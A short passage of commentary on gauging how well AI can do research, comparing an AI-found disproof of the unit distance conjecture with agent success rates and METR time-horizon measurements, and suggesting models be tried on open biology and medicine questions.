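The disproof now adds little to direct measurements of how well AI can do AI research. By November, one such measurement showed that an OpenAI agent succeeded 25% of the time at writing code for serving models. A guess based on the unit distance proof would probably have been too optimistic.

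The disproof shows that a model could produce a result that experts wanted and didn't have, even though it couldn't do so every time. METR's time horizons can't easily capture this, because researchers need to know how long a person takes to do a task before they can place it on the scale, and nobody had settled the unit distance conjecture in eighty years. The disproof is a good reason to try models on unanswered questions in biology and medicine, with enough laboratory work to find out which of their answers are right.
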